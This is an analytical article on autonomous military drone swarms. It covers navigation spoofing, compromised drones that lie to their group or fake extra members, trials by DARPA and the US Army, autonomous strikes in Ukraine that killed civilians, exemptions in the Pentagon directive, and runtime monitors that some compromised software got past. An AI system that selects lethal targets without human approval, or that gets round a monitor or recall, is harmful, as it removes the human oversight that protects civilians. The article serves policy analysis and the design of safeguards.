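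Digital signatures can't get an order through jamming, and they can't show who is sitting at the control station. If the enemy captures the station with its keys, the orders it sends from there will pass every check. The force can cancel the stolen keys, but the cancellation message also has to reach every drone.

Some orders warrant more protection than others, because a false order to attack can kill people, while a false order to stop usually makes the mission fail. Designers could require signatures from two people to widen a geofence or add a target type, but accept a stop order signed by any one of several authorised people.

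### Navigation without satellites

A false position is especially dangerous because it can defeat the operating limits without changing them. The geofence around the village in the earlier example was set 680 metres out, which allowed for a 30-metre error in the drone's position. If false satellite signals shift the drone's calculated position by a kilometre, the software will still apply the boundary, but in the wrong place.

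A drone can estimate its movement from onboard motion sensors, but the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance flown, it is off by 240 metres after 12 kilometres, eight times the error the geofence allowed for. Cameras can correct the drift by comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukrainian military intelligence has documented one such system, Susanin, on a recent version of Russia's Geran-4 attack drone. According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, some Ukrainian systems work the same way. Fog, snow or open water can leave the camera with nothing to match, and shelling can change the ground so much that the stored images are out of date.

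The drones in a swarm can also measure their distances to each other. This helps them keep formation, but the whole group can have the right spacing and still be in the wrong place.

The safest way to detect spoofing is to compare several sources of position data. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second can't move 500 metres in five seconds, so software should reject a satellite position that implies it did. A false position that shifts slowly is harder to catch and may show up only when compared with camera images. If the sources conflict, the drone should suspend its attacks, because it can't apply a geofence or a no-strike list without knowing where it is.

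### Captured drones

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outsiders interfering with the weapon. It leaves the technical details to other standards.

*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) cites security testers who gained full access to several commercial robots made by the Chinese company Unitree.

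A common protection is to store keys in a chip that erases them if someone opens the case. A hard landing might trigger the erasure, and a well-equipped laboratory may eventually get around it. The chip also adds cost to drones that armies want to buy cheaply. Giving each drone its own key, valid for one mission, limits what a captor gains. The captor can then impersonate only that drone, and only for a few hours, but can still send the other drones false reports with a valid signature during that time.

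### How a group agrees when some members lie

In the engineering sense, a drone "lies" if it sends false or contradictory messages for any reason. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), a paper on robot swarms that check facts together, notes that deliberate and accidental lies are often impossible to tell apart. A robot with a dirty sensor may send the same wrong reading as a robot programmed to mislead the others.

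*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), the classic analysis, describes generals around a city who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. In a group of three, one member sending false messages is enough to prevent reliable agreement. Suppose drone A leads, and B and C follow. A tells B to continue, but C reports that A ordered a return. Either A sent two different orders or C is misreporting the order it received, and B cannot tell which.

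A fourth drone solves the problem. If D sends false messages, B receives "continue" from A and C and "return" from D, and follows the majority. If A sends a different order to each follower, B, C and D exchange the orders they received. All three end up with the same list and apply the same rule to it, so they at least act together.

When messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* that send false information. Ten to twelve drones can therefore tolerate three, but 13 are needed to tolerate four. In the original method, four drones need nine radio messages to agree on one order when one of them sends false information, and ten drones need 3,609 when three do. Later methods need far fewer.

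Signatures remove the 3*f* + 1 limit. If A signs two contradictory orders, B and C can compare them and prove that A sent both. Lamport and colleagues showed that honest members can then agree on an order despite any number of liars, as long as they can reach each other through honest members. Their basic method also assumes that every message arrives, which jamming prevents. A general who receives no order retreats by default, much like a drone that goes home when it loses contact.

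However, drones can agree on an order that is wrong. If a compromised scout signs a false report of a launcher at a school, ten drones can all agree on that target.

Compromised drones can also defeat the majority rule that the earlier swarm of 12 used when it split into groups of seven and five. Suppose two of the seven are compromised and fly high enough to communicate with both sides of the ridge. If they claim to belong to both groups, the group of five will also count seven members, and both groups will calculate that they have a majority. Signed membership lists could expose the double claim, but only after the groups regain contact.

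### Cutting off a suspect

Robots can tolerate more liars than the classic limit allows if they have evidence beyond the messages themselves. Kaminsky and colleagues had five honest ground robots agree on a direction while three malicious ones interfered. Each malicious robot pretended to be three, so nine of the 14 apparent members were false, whereas the classic limit for a group of 14 is four.

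The honest robots measured the directions from which radio signals arrived, because several "robots" transmitting from one spot are probably one robot. They accepted a teammate only once the evidence was strong enough. In 35 trials, they never trusted a false member, and they needed about 40 measurements per link on average to classify everyone correctly. On the same recordings, robots using an older method, which was to trust first and correct mistakes later, accepted about 70 malicious messages per trial, and the group ended up with an unsafe direction every time. In simulations of the new method with up to 500 honest and 500 malicious robots, the honest robots again trusted no malicious ones.

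These are strong results, but the method assumes that the set of malicious links doesn't change. An enemy who takes over a drone halfway through a mission would start with the trust built up by the drone's earlier behavior. The detector also has to be better than chance, and an enemy who learns to fool it could prevent that.

*Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces*, by Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues (2026), tests similar safeguards in 2,350 simulated missions, mostly with eight drones exploring buildings, tunnels and forests. One compromised drone faked extra drones that claimed areas to search and reported walls that didn't exist. With eight fake drones and no defence, the uncompromised drones left up to a quarter of the space unexplored on average, and 45% in offices.

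The most useful defence was a quarantine, in which a drone ignored a teammate's data until it had seen that teammate itself, or until two others that it had seen confirmed the sighting. This brought exploration back to normal. With no attacker, the quarantine raised the time needed to explore 90% of the space from 134 to 155 seconds, a fairly small increase. But two compromised drones working together still got false data past it, probably by confirming sightings of teammates the other had invented. Signatures would stop a compromised drone from inventing teammates but, as Mahesh and colleagues note, not from sending false data under its own valid name. Their tests did not include that case.

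Another weakness of excluding robots by vote is that malicious robots can vote too. In Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues' *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), robots submit lists of suspects, and the group removes any robot that appears on at least half of them. In one simulation, a healthy group of 12 faced a stream of malicious newcomers. When newcomers had to supply ten valid measurements before voting, the malicious share rose to as much as 80% but fell below a third by the end. When they needed only one, the newcomers helped to vote out honest robots and kept control. Tests with eight real robots, run once for each setting, followed a similar pattern.

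Honest robots were also excluded in Zakir and colleagues' tests, particularly when the malicious ones lied subtly. In Mahesh and colleagues' missions, a drone wrongly cut off an honest teammate only twice. *Swarm Oracle* uses a gentler method that lowers a suspect's reputation but lets it recover. That works for a scout with a dirty lens, but an armed drone under suspicion should immediately lose its permission to attack, and only a person should be able to restore it.

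Excluding an armed drone from the swarm doesn't disarm it. The other drones can ignore its messages, but it may not carry out an order to land. The operator has to know at once so they can warn nearby troops and air defences. None of these experiments covered that problem. They used small ground robots or simulations, so they are better evidence for the methods than for how a fast armed swarm would perform under jamming.

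### DARPA's CODE trials

The US military tested drone cooperation without a working communications link years before the current war in Ukraine made it urgent. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes the aim as having one person supervise several aircraft that find and engage targets under established rules of engagement.

In a three-week test series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, a human mission commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. The tests then cut off their communications and satellite navigation for long periods. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft continued without live human direction and engaged both planned and unexpected targets.

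The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six Tigershark drones and up to 14 simulated aircraft in four runs. DARPA (2019) said that drones that lost contact had previously reverted to their last programmed mission, whereas a CODE group could share information and adapt. The Navy's aviation command was to take over the software that year.

The trials showed that a small group of drones could keep working together when jammed. They provided much less evidence about whether the group would attack the right targets. The targets and threats in the final runs were virtual, and the Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA's announcements include no figures for mistaken engagements. The US rule on lost communications, still in force at the time, would have barred a semi-autonomous weapon from attacking targets that appeared after the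 link failed.

### How jamming increases autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides towards more onboard autonomy, mainly for the last part of the flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The operator marks a target, and the software follows it for the last few seconds if the signal disappears, as it often does just before impact. HuffPost reports that a steep dive can also cut the signal by making a drone's Starlink antenna lose the satellites. Some Russian Geran drones can also continue to a target that a pilot has selected.

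So far, jamming seems to have led to much more automation of navigation and guidance than of target selection, and people still do most of the remaining work. The Norwegian journalist Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots flew the drones by hand until the final stretch. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, but concludes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish. Zhluktenko says that humans remain significantly involved in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing the target.

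An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

The attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 shows how an attacker can adapt to effective jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said one set of jammers now protected the city from satellite-guided Shahed drones and another from radio-controlled ones. The drones still hitting Kyiv therefore guided themselves, and he said they struck practically "at random". According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the day's attacks killed at least nine people and injured 49.

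Beskrestnov is a Ukrainian official who wrote the account on the day of the attack, and outsiders can't check what the drones were aiming at. But it fits the wider pattern. Jamming blocked two ways of guiding the drones, and Russia kept attacking with a third that has no link to jam.

### Fewer links to attack, but no recall

A more autonomous swarm can be more secure because it depends on fewer orders that an enemy could jam and accepts fewer that an enemy could forge. A swarm that needs one short message an hour is much harder to disrupt than one that needs continuous video.

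If a swarm accepts no orders after launch, the enemy can't hijack it by radio, but its operators also lose the link they need to correct mistakes. For example, if the swarm takes off at 11:50 and a ceasefire begins at noon, its commander can't call it back. Verbruggen lists the limited ability to change a swarm's behaviour after launch among its strategic problems. Autonomy also leaves the swarm open to decoys and false satellite signals, and without a link no operator can notice that something has gone wrong.

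A swarm could refuse new targets and wider limits after launch but still accept signed orders to hold fire or come home. An enemy who forged those orders could stop the attack but couldn't redirect it at someone else. A stolen key might still stop several swarms at once, so each mission would need its own key. Jamming could also block a recall. If a ceasefire starts at noon, a commander who launches at 11:50 should set every approval to expire before then, so that the swarm doesn't attack during the ceasefire even if the recall never arrives.

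## How much autonomy different missions are given

A commander might accept a swarm that nobody can recall if it only photographs a river crossing, but probably not if it attacks vehicles in a town. The table below arranges six kinds of mission roughly by how much harm a mistake could do. The human roles and times are generalisations, and some of the cases that follow are exceptions. The last column shows whether an autonomous version would need review by senior officials under the US directive on autonomous weapons.

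| Mission | Usual human role | Time to decide | What a mistake could do | US senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and supply | Sets the area or destination and watches for problems | Minutes to hours | Lose a vehicle, injure a bystander or produce a false report that leads to an attack | Not covered if unarmed |
| Decoys and electronic attack | Sets the area, the time and the signals to imitate or jam | Seconds to minutes | Disrupt civilian radio or navigation | Not covered if unarmed; jamming of equipment is normally exempt |
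| Defence against drones and missiles | Switches the system on, watches and can stop it | Seconds to a minute or two | Shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft | Exempt under certain conditions |
| Strikes on approved equipment | Selects each target or a specific group | Usually minutes | Hit the wrong vehicle, or people near the right one | Exempt, because the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| Strikes on equipment the software finds | Sets the area, target types and duration | Minutes before launch, perhaps none afterwards | Destroy a civilian vehicle and kill the people in it | Required, unless a defensive exemption applies |
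| Strikes on people | Normally approves each attack | Seconds to hours | Kill a civilian or a soldier who is surrendering | Required, unless an operator selected the targets |

### Robots that search but do not fire

In mid-October 2026, DARPA tested four ground robots at Fort Knox in Kentucky. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, which draws on a DARPA blog post, an operator received satellite images and a tip about a simulated threat, then sent the robots to the area. One drove ahead to scout while the other three waited. Others then moved up to support it, and the team fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. The last robot came over a ridge to assess the result.

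The robots moved and detected targets by themselves, but an operator had to approve any attack. Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said they "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". The trial is good evidence that engineers can automate the search and still leave the decision to fire with a person. It is weaker evidence of what an army would do in combat, because the threat was simulated and no jamming was reported. DARPA planned further tests with soldiers for December.

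The Army made a similar choice in Project Sandhills 2.0, a trial at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. Soldiers practised breaching obstacles with drone swarms, autonomous trucks, mine detectors and robots carrying breaching equipment. According to Military Times, the trial also included an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to engage. US policy would probably have let the Army field a turret that fired by itself under supervision, so the Army kept a larger human role than the rules required.

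Software gets the most freedom in reconnaissance and supply missions, partly because a mistake often means losing only a machine. According to Inside GNSS, soldiers in a November 2025 exercise at Fort Irwin, California, used robotic vehicles with DARPA's software for long-range reconnaissance traditionally done by crewed scout teams. But a reconnaissance mistake can still contribute to a death. For example, if the software labels a school bus as a rocket launcher, an officer may approve an attack on it.

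Low-risk missions are not always autonomous either. Ukrainian forces use many ground robots to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded, but most of these are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to two retired Army leaders cited by Military Times. Driving across shelled ground is much harder to automate than flying over it.

### Decoys and electronic attack

A decoy swarm can imitate larger aircraft so that the enemy switches on its radars or wastes missiles. Other drones can then jam the radars. A radar might transmit for only ten seconds, so an operator who had to approve each burst of jamming would often be too late. It makes more sense for a person to set the area, frequencies and duration beforehand and let the software react.

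The U.S. Department of Defense directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment. Non-kinetic force works through means such as radio signals rather than physical impact or explosion. The exemption doesn't require an operator to supervise the weapon.

Jamming may endanger people who depend on the equipment it affects. A swarm that jams satellite navigation could mislead an air ambulance, and a drone that loses its signal could fall on a busy street. The usual argument for giving jamming missions more autonomy is that jamming destroys nothing and ends when the jammer switches off. The exemption depends on the kind of force and the target, so commanders still have to consider the indirect effects when they set the limits.

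### Defence against drones and missiles

If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres per second, the crew has at most 25 seconds to identify it, choose a weapon and fire. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover five kilometres, which leaves time for a person to approve the shot.

A large group of drones removes that advantage. An operator who needs ten seconds per target can approve shots at ten drones in 100 seconds. If 30 arrive together, the operator has no time in that window to decide on the other 20. Sending more weapons than the defender can handle is called a saturation attack.

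The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defence systems often have a fully automatic mode for such attacks, in which the computer picks targets and fires while people supervise, according to Breaking Defense. In the example, a commander could require approval for each shot until the operator falls behind, then switch to automatic. But an enemy who knew this could send 11 cheap decoys to trigger the switch. A second operator would raise the threshold for giving up individual approval to 20 drones.

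A defensive system can still kill people by mistake, because an aircraft that counts as equipment on a radar screen may have a crew. Breaking Defense mentions Patriot launchers that fired in error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot missiles shot down a British and a US aircraft that year, killing three aircrew.

### The exemptions for defensive weapons

Besides semi-autonomous weapons and non-lethal electronic attack, the directive exempts two kinds of defensive weapon from senior review. Both must be operator-supervised, and both may select and attack only equipment:

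- weapons that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on bases with people in them, or on vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board;
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels.

The case for the first exemption is fairly strong. The defender may have only seconds to respond, and people on the ship or base could die if nobody fires. The target is usually a missile or drone with no one aboard, approaching a known place, and an operator can stop the system if it starts to go wrong.

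Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to the second exemption, because the force loses a machine if the defence of an uncrewed vehicle fails. The directive also doesn't limit this exemption to time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as protecting it. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, even though tanks usually have people inside.

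The same problem could easily arise with a swarm. Suppose two armed drones escort eight scouts over enemy territory. Under a narrow reading of the exemption, the escorts may attack an air defence vehicle that is about to fire at a scout. Under a broad one, they may hunt every air defence vehicle in the area, since any of them could threaten the scouts later. They would then be carrying out an offensive mission without the review meant for it. The Pentagon could close this gap by limiting the exemption to defence against imminent attacks on the drones, as it already does in effect for crewed vehicles and bases.

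Critics also object to the 2023 wording on networked defence, which can leave nobody on site to shut a weapon down. Breaking Defense concludes that such a weapon may still fire when the network fails. That could save a base if the enemy jams its communications before a missile attack, but it could also let a malfunction continue. Whether the exemption extends that far is debatable, since operators can by definition stop an operator-supervised weapon. The directive doesn't specify whether a weapon keeps that status after losing contact.

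The exemptions come with some checks. Officials must document why a weapon qualifies before formal development and again before fielding. The weapon still needs a legal review, and combatant commanders need specific approval to use or modify it in ways that fall outside the exemption. But outsiders can't easily judge how well these checks work. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. By January 2023, the Pentagon was telling campaigners that it couldn't comment on specific weapons.

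CSIS objects on different grounds that officials still apply the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly to drones and munitions, not to the software that directs them. Suppose a program on a headquarters server picks a target and sends a drone to attack it. The drone only carries out an order, but no person has selected the target. CSIS wants the definition to cover such software explicitly. This would matter for a swarm with a central controller, where a machine that carries no weapon might make the decision to attack.

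Officials are also under pressure to approve defences quickly. In November 2026, Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Unauthorised drone flights over US bases had surged, so slow approval was dangerous. The memo still refers to legal reviews, but an official who has to report every refusal has a reason to interpret an exemption generously.

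### Strikes on equipment a person has approved

Most of the armed swarms described so far, including those that use Swarmer's and Auterion's software, are meant to attack targets that a person has selected. The operator often has time to do this because a parked launcher may stay where it is for several minutes, and drones can circle while the operator looks at the picture.

Anduril's Altius drones operate with more human approval than their design requires, according to Just Security. This is plausible and fits US practice elsewhere, but the account relies on a three-year-old statement from the manufacturer and doesn't establish how every military customer uses the drones.

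Reports can make a weapon sound more independent than it is, as with Ukraine's Bumblebee drones. They had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, according to a New York Times report summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az. According to the summary, the functions that drones can now perform without an operator include take-off, navigation, target recognition and pursuit up to the final strike. Developers have also linked several drones so that they can attack in a coordinated sequence.

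That could describe a drone that chooses whom to attack, or one that follows a target its pilot has marked. The second capability, the "target lock" described earlier, is much more common. Until recently, it was the only large-scale use of machine vision on either side, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a later New York Times investigation.

### Strikes on equipment the software finds

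Weapons that find their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars and attacks them. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A radar is fairly easy to recognise because few civilian objects transmit a similar signal, but the signal doesn't show whether there is a house next to the radar.

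Recognising objects by camera is harder. The best-known Russian attempt is the V2U, which Russia first used in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the US company Nvidia, and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia chose this method because jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. When V2Us attack in groups, they sometimes get their queue for targets wrong.

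Investigators can learn from a captured V2U which computer it carries and whether it has software for recognising targets. It is much harder to find out how often the drone has attacked without an operator's decision. This uncertainty shows in a CSIS paper, which found no truly autonomous drone in the field and named the V2U as the closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements are compatible only if "fully autonomous" is a less demanding term than "truly autonomous".

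Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had also tested such a weapon, a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but was not yet mass-producing it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He ran the ministry until that month, so his account is good evidence that the tests took place. He is also a prominent advocate of robotic warfare and was considering a job with a company developing new weapons, possibly including this one. Together with the Swedish test described earlier, the strikes suggest that the technology is no longer confined to Russia.

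### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, but that its software selected the target on arrival. They said the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks.

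The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the petrol station's tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The deaths seem to have resulted from a flying error rather than from software mistaking people for a target, and a human pilot might have hit the same building. The people who sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city had already created most of the danger to civilians, whichever tank it chose.

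Several pieces of evidence support the investigators' account:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were.
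- One computer was unencrypted. Ukrainian officials said it contained images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

The missing antenna is convincing evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. It doesn't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The code is the strongest evidence that software chose the target, but the public has to rely on Ukrainian officials' description of it. The two modules that reporters photographed came from other drones, and the newspaper didn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

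Other evidence supports the account. Three days before the strike, the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, the defence adviser quoted earlier, that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers at Zaporizhzhia. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The drone probably flew without an operator and used AI to aim, but it is less certain exactly what its software could select on its own.

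If the operators selected the petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to hit, the drone might count as semi-autonomous under the US definition. If the software could attack any propane tank it recognised on the way, the drone was autonomous. TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty* mixes up the two, saying in one passage that the drone chose its own final target and in another that it locked on only after an operator had picked one. Vadim Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted in Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, described the drone more modestly as a pre-programmed tool trained to pursue certain objects.

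It is also unclear whether the six drones were a swarm or separate drones with the same destination. They flew together, but without radio they could have coordinated only by sight or by a shared plan, and the published accounts don't describe them dividing up a task.

### Strikes on people

Software that attacks people has to apply the rules that are hardest to express as settings, such as the ban on attacking someone who is surrendering. The US exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, but none that attack people. The Pentagon could still approve such a weapon after that review, whereas the ICRC wants a treaty to ban it.

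Neither of the two most notable reported cases is well established. The first is the disputed use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, described earlier. The missing data connection doesn't show that the Kargu-2 chose people to attack, because a drone without one may be continuing towards a target its operator had already selected. Investigators would need its settings, its flight records or a reliable witness to show that the drone made the choice. The manufacturer's denial is also weak evidence, because the company has a commercial reason to deny it.

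The second case is a report, described in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), that Ukrainian forces tested a swarm of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. After someone switched the drones to "Terminator mode", they reportedly cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers.

If true, this would be a clear example of a swarm choosing people to kill. But the claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and became public about two years after the supposed test. Ukraine's government hasn't confirmed it and officially says it doesn't field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons with little or no data link may leave no video or operator logs, which makes such an attack hard to prove and equally hard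 for a government to disprove.

### Israeli and Chinese swarms

Israel's Harpy is an early example of a weapon that finds its own targets. According to Kallenborn, Israel was also the first to use a drone swarm in combat, in May 2021. But the Harpy's ability to choose a radar doesn't show that the drones in the 2021 swarm chose their own targets. The swarm's use in combat doesn't show how much its software decided either, because a swarm can find a rocket crew and leave the attack to a person or a different weapon.

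Chinese swarm tests have mostly attracted attention for their size. In 2017 the state-owned company CETC flew 119 fixed-wing drones together, and in 2020 it showed a swarm launching from tubes on a truck. These tests demonstrated launch and coordination, but they provide little evidence of who would approve an attack. China's stated position is that people should be able to suspend a highly autonomous weapon at any time. That would allow a swarm to choose its own targets as long as someone could stop it, which might not be possible under heavy jamming.

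### Whether autonomy follows risk

Military officials often say they match autonomy to risk, giving software more freedom where a mistake would do less harm. The US exemptions and the trials at Fort Knox and Fort Bragg partly follow this idea. If risk were the only factor, armies would automate supply first and attacks in cities last.

The war in Ukraine doesn't fit that pattern. Humans still drive most supply robots, while an attack drone with no radio antenna has killed people in a city. Speed can't explain the Molniya strike, because a petrol station doesn't move and the attackers could take their time selecting a target. The more likely reason for the drone's autonomy is that it is very hard to jam a drone that needs neither a pilot's signal nor satellite navigation. According to Digi24, AI can also make such a drone more accurate than one programmed to hit fixed coordinates.

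Air defence is less useful for deciding between the two explanations because both apply. Automatic fire is attractive because there are only seconds to react, and more acceptable because most targets have nobody on board. The Fort Bragg turret is a better test. Its targets were drones, so the risk was fairly low and policy would probably have allowed more autonomy. The Army still kept a person in charge of firing, in a trial where no real attack forced it to hurry.

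Besides jamming and speed, staffing gives both armies a strong reason to automate. CSIS estimates that a typical strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people. Fedorov's main argument for robots is that they keep soldiers away from the front, which suggests that militaries consider risk but give the most weight to the risk to their own side. For example, the Russians who sent an autonomous drone into Zaporizhzhia endangered the people there but took little risk themselves.

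Constant jamming and a shortage of soldiers don't by themselves make drones autonomous. Robert Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's drone forces, predicted in September 2024 that Ukrainian drones would no longer need human pilots within six to eight months. Two years later, most still did. The software has to work well enough first, and governments can also limit autonomy. The United States appears to have done so until now, but its April 2026 targeting manual says it expects this to change. According to NDTV, the manual also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

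On this evidence, armies' policies and trials generally allow less autonomy where a mistake could do more harm, but armies follow this pattern much less closely when jamming or a shortage of people makes human control hard to maintain. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders could come to see removing the human as a practical necessity before anyone has formally approved it. It calls on the Pentagon to specify when they may do so, particularly under jamming. Reviewers could start by asking for two lists for every armed swarm, one of what its software may decide with a working link and one of what it may decide without. Anything that appears only on the second list is a permission the swarm gains by losing contact.

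## How to test whether a swarm stays within its limits

A swarm's operating limits are the area, time, target types and permitted actions set before the mission. Before a commander relies on these limits, testers have to find out whether the software keeps the drones within them, including in situations nobody planned for.

### Why testing one drone does not test a swarm

Suppose a drone can be in one of six modes: searching, tracking, attacking, relaying, holding or returning. A tester can probably try all six in an afternoon. Twenty such drones have 6²⁰ possible combinations of modes, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A simulator that checked a million combinations per second would need about 116 years to check them all, even without varying the drones' positions, their batteries or the weather.

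Testers have to track which drone is in which mode, because it matters a great deal whether the drone that is attacking is the one next to a village. If the drones were interchangeable, testers would only have to count how many were in each mode, which would leave 53,130 cases. Most combinations of drones and modes are presumably harmless, but testers can't reliably tell in advance which ones aren't.

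Emergent behaviour makes testing harder because it appears only in the group. Suppose every drone has two rules: stay inside the geofence, and keep at least ten metres from other drones. A drone flying alone can pass every test of the first rule because it never has a neighbour to avoid. When five drones gather near the fence, they move apart to keep their distance. If the software gives priority to avoiding collisions, the outermost drone crosses the fence. This can happen without any faulty parts, and more solo flights would not reveal the problem.

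### What a run of clean trials proves

If the whole swarm completes 300 independent missions without breaching any limit, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1% of missions. A swarm that breached a limit in 1% of missions would have only about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing all 300 without a breach. For other large numbers of missions without a breach, dividing three by the number of missions gives the approximate upper bound on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

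| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1%, or one in 1,000 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% | More than 8 years |

If the swarm fails once, testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to show that its failure rate is below 1%. Even a rate of one in 1,000 may be too high for an armed swarm, because a force that flew 50 missions a day would have a failure every 20 days on average.

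Drones on the same flight may not count as independent trials, because they share the same software, wind and radio conditions. If one fails, the others may fail too. Fifteen flights with 20 drones each add up to 300 drone flights, but at worst they give testers only 15 independent trials, and 15 trials without a failure leave open a failure rate of up to 18%.

### Enemies and conditions that differ from the tests

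These figures apply only to missions that resemble the trials. Suppose the recognition software mistakes lorries with a certain striped cover for rocket launchers. If one lorry in 1,000 on the test range had that cover, testers would rarely see the mistake. An enemy who discovered it could put the same cover on every lorry in the valley, and all 20 drones would probably make the same error.

Conditions can change without enemy involvement. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, Horaira (2026) simulated drones that arrange themselves into shapes. Horaira tuned the control settings on two shapes at the middle two of four difficulty levels, and the tuned settings beat hand-chosen ones by 16% at those levels. At the hardest level, with a short radio range and half of all messages lost, the tuned swarm never formed a heart, one of the two shapes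 used for tuning, while the hand-chosen settings succeeded in 63% of runs. Testing only at the middle two levels would have led to choosing the settings that failed at the hardest one.

Testers can ask a team to play the enemy and search for weaknesses. This finds faults that random trials miss, but it doesn't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how hard the real enemy will search. If the software is updated after 300 clean trials, testers have to show that those results still apply to the new version.

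### Runtime monitors

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by using a runtime monitor, rather than the complex software, to enforce the limits. The monitor is a small program that checks commands during the flight and overrides the complex software when a drone is about to break a limit. Because the monitor is small, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than the complex software. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarming* (2025) describes one version, in which the autopilot can bypass a faulty AI mission computer and put the drone into a safe mode.

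A monitor can make very strict safety targets more realistic. By the shortcut above, showing fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million flight hours would take about 30 million hours without a failure, equivalent to 100 drones flying day and night for 34 years. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) calculates that a swarm could in theory meet this target with a separate hardware monitor more than 99.91% reliable. About 3,300 trials without a failure could demonstrate that reliability, as long as the monitor and the software it checks don't fail for the same reason.

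The override has to be outside the software it restrains. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, simulated two drones and a ground vehicle responding to an intruding drone on a coast. In their first version, a monitor could veto a command, but it relied on the vehicle's steering program to apply the veto. When the researchers simulated a compromised steering program, the monitor prevented none of the resulting collisions. They then added an independent gate that passed only approved commands to the autopilot, and the gate prevented all the collisions.

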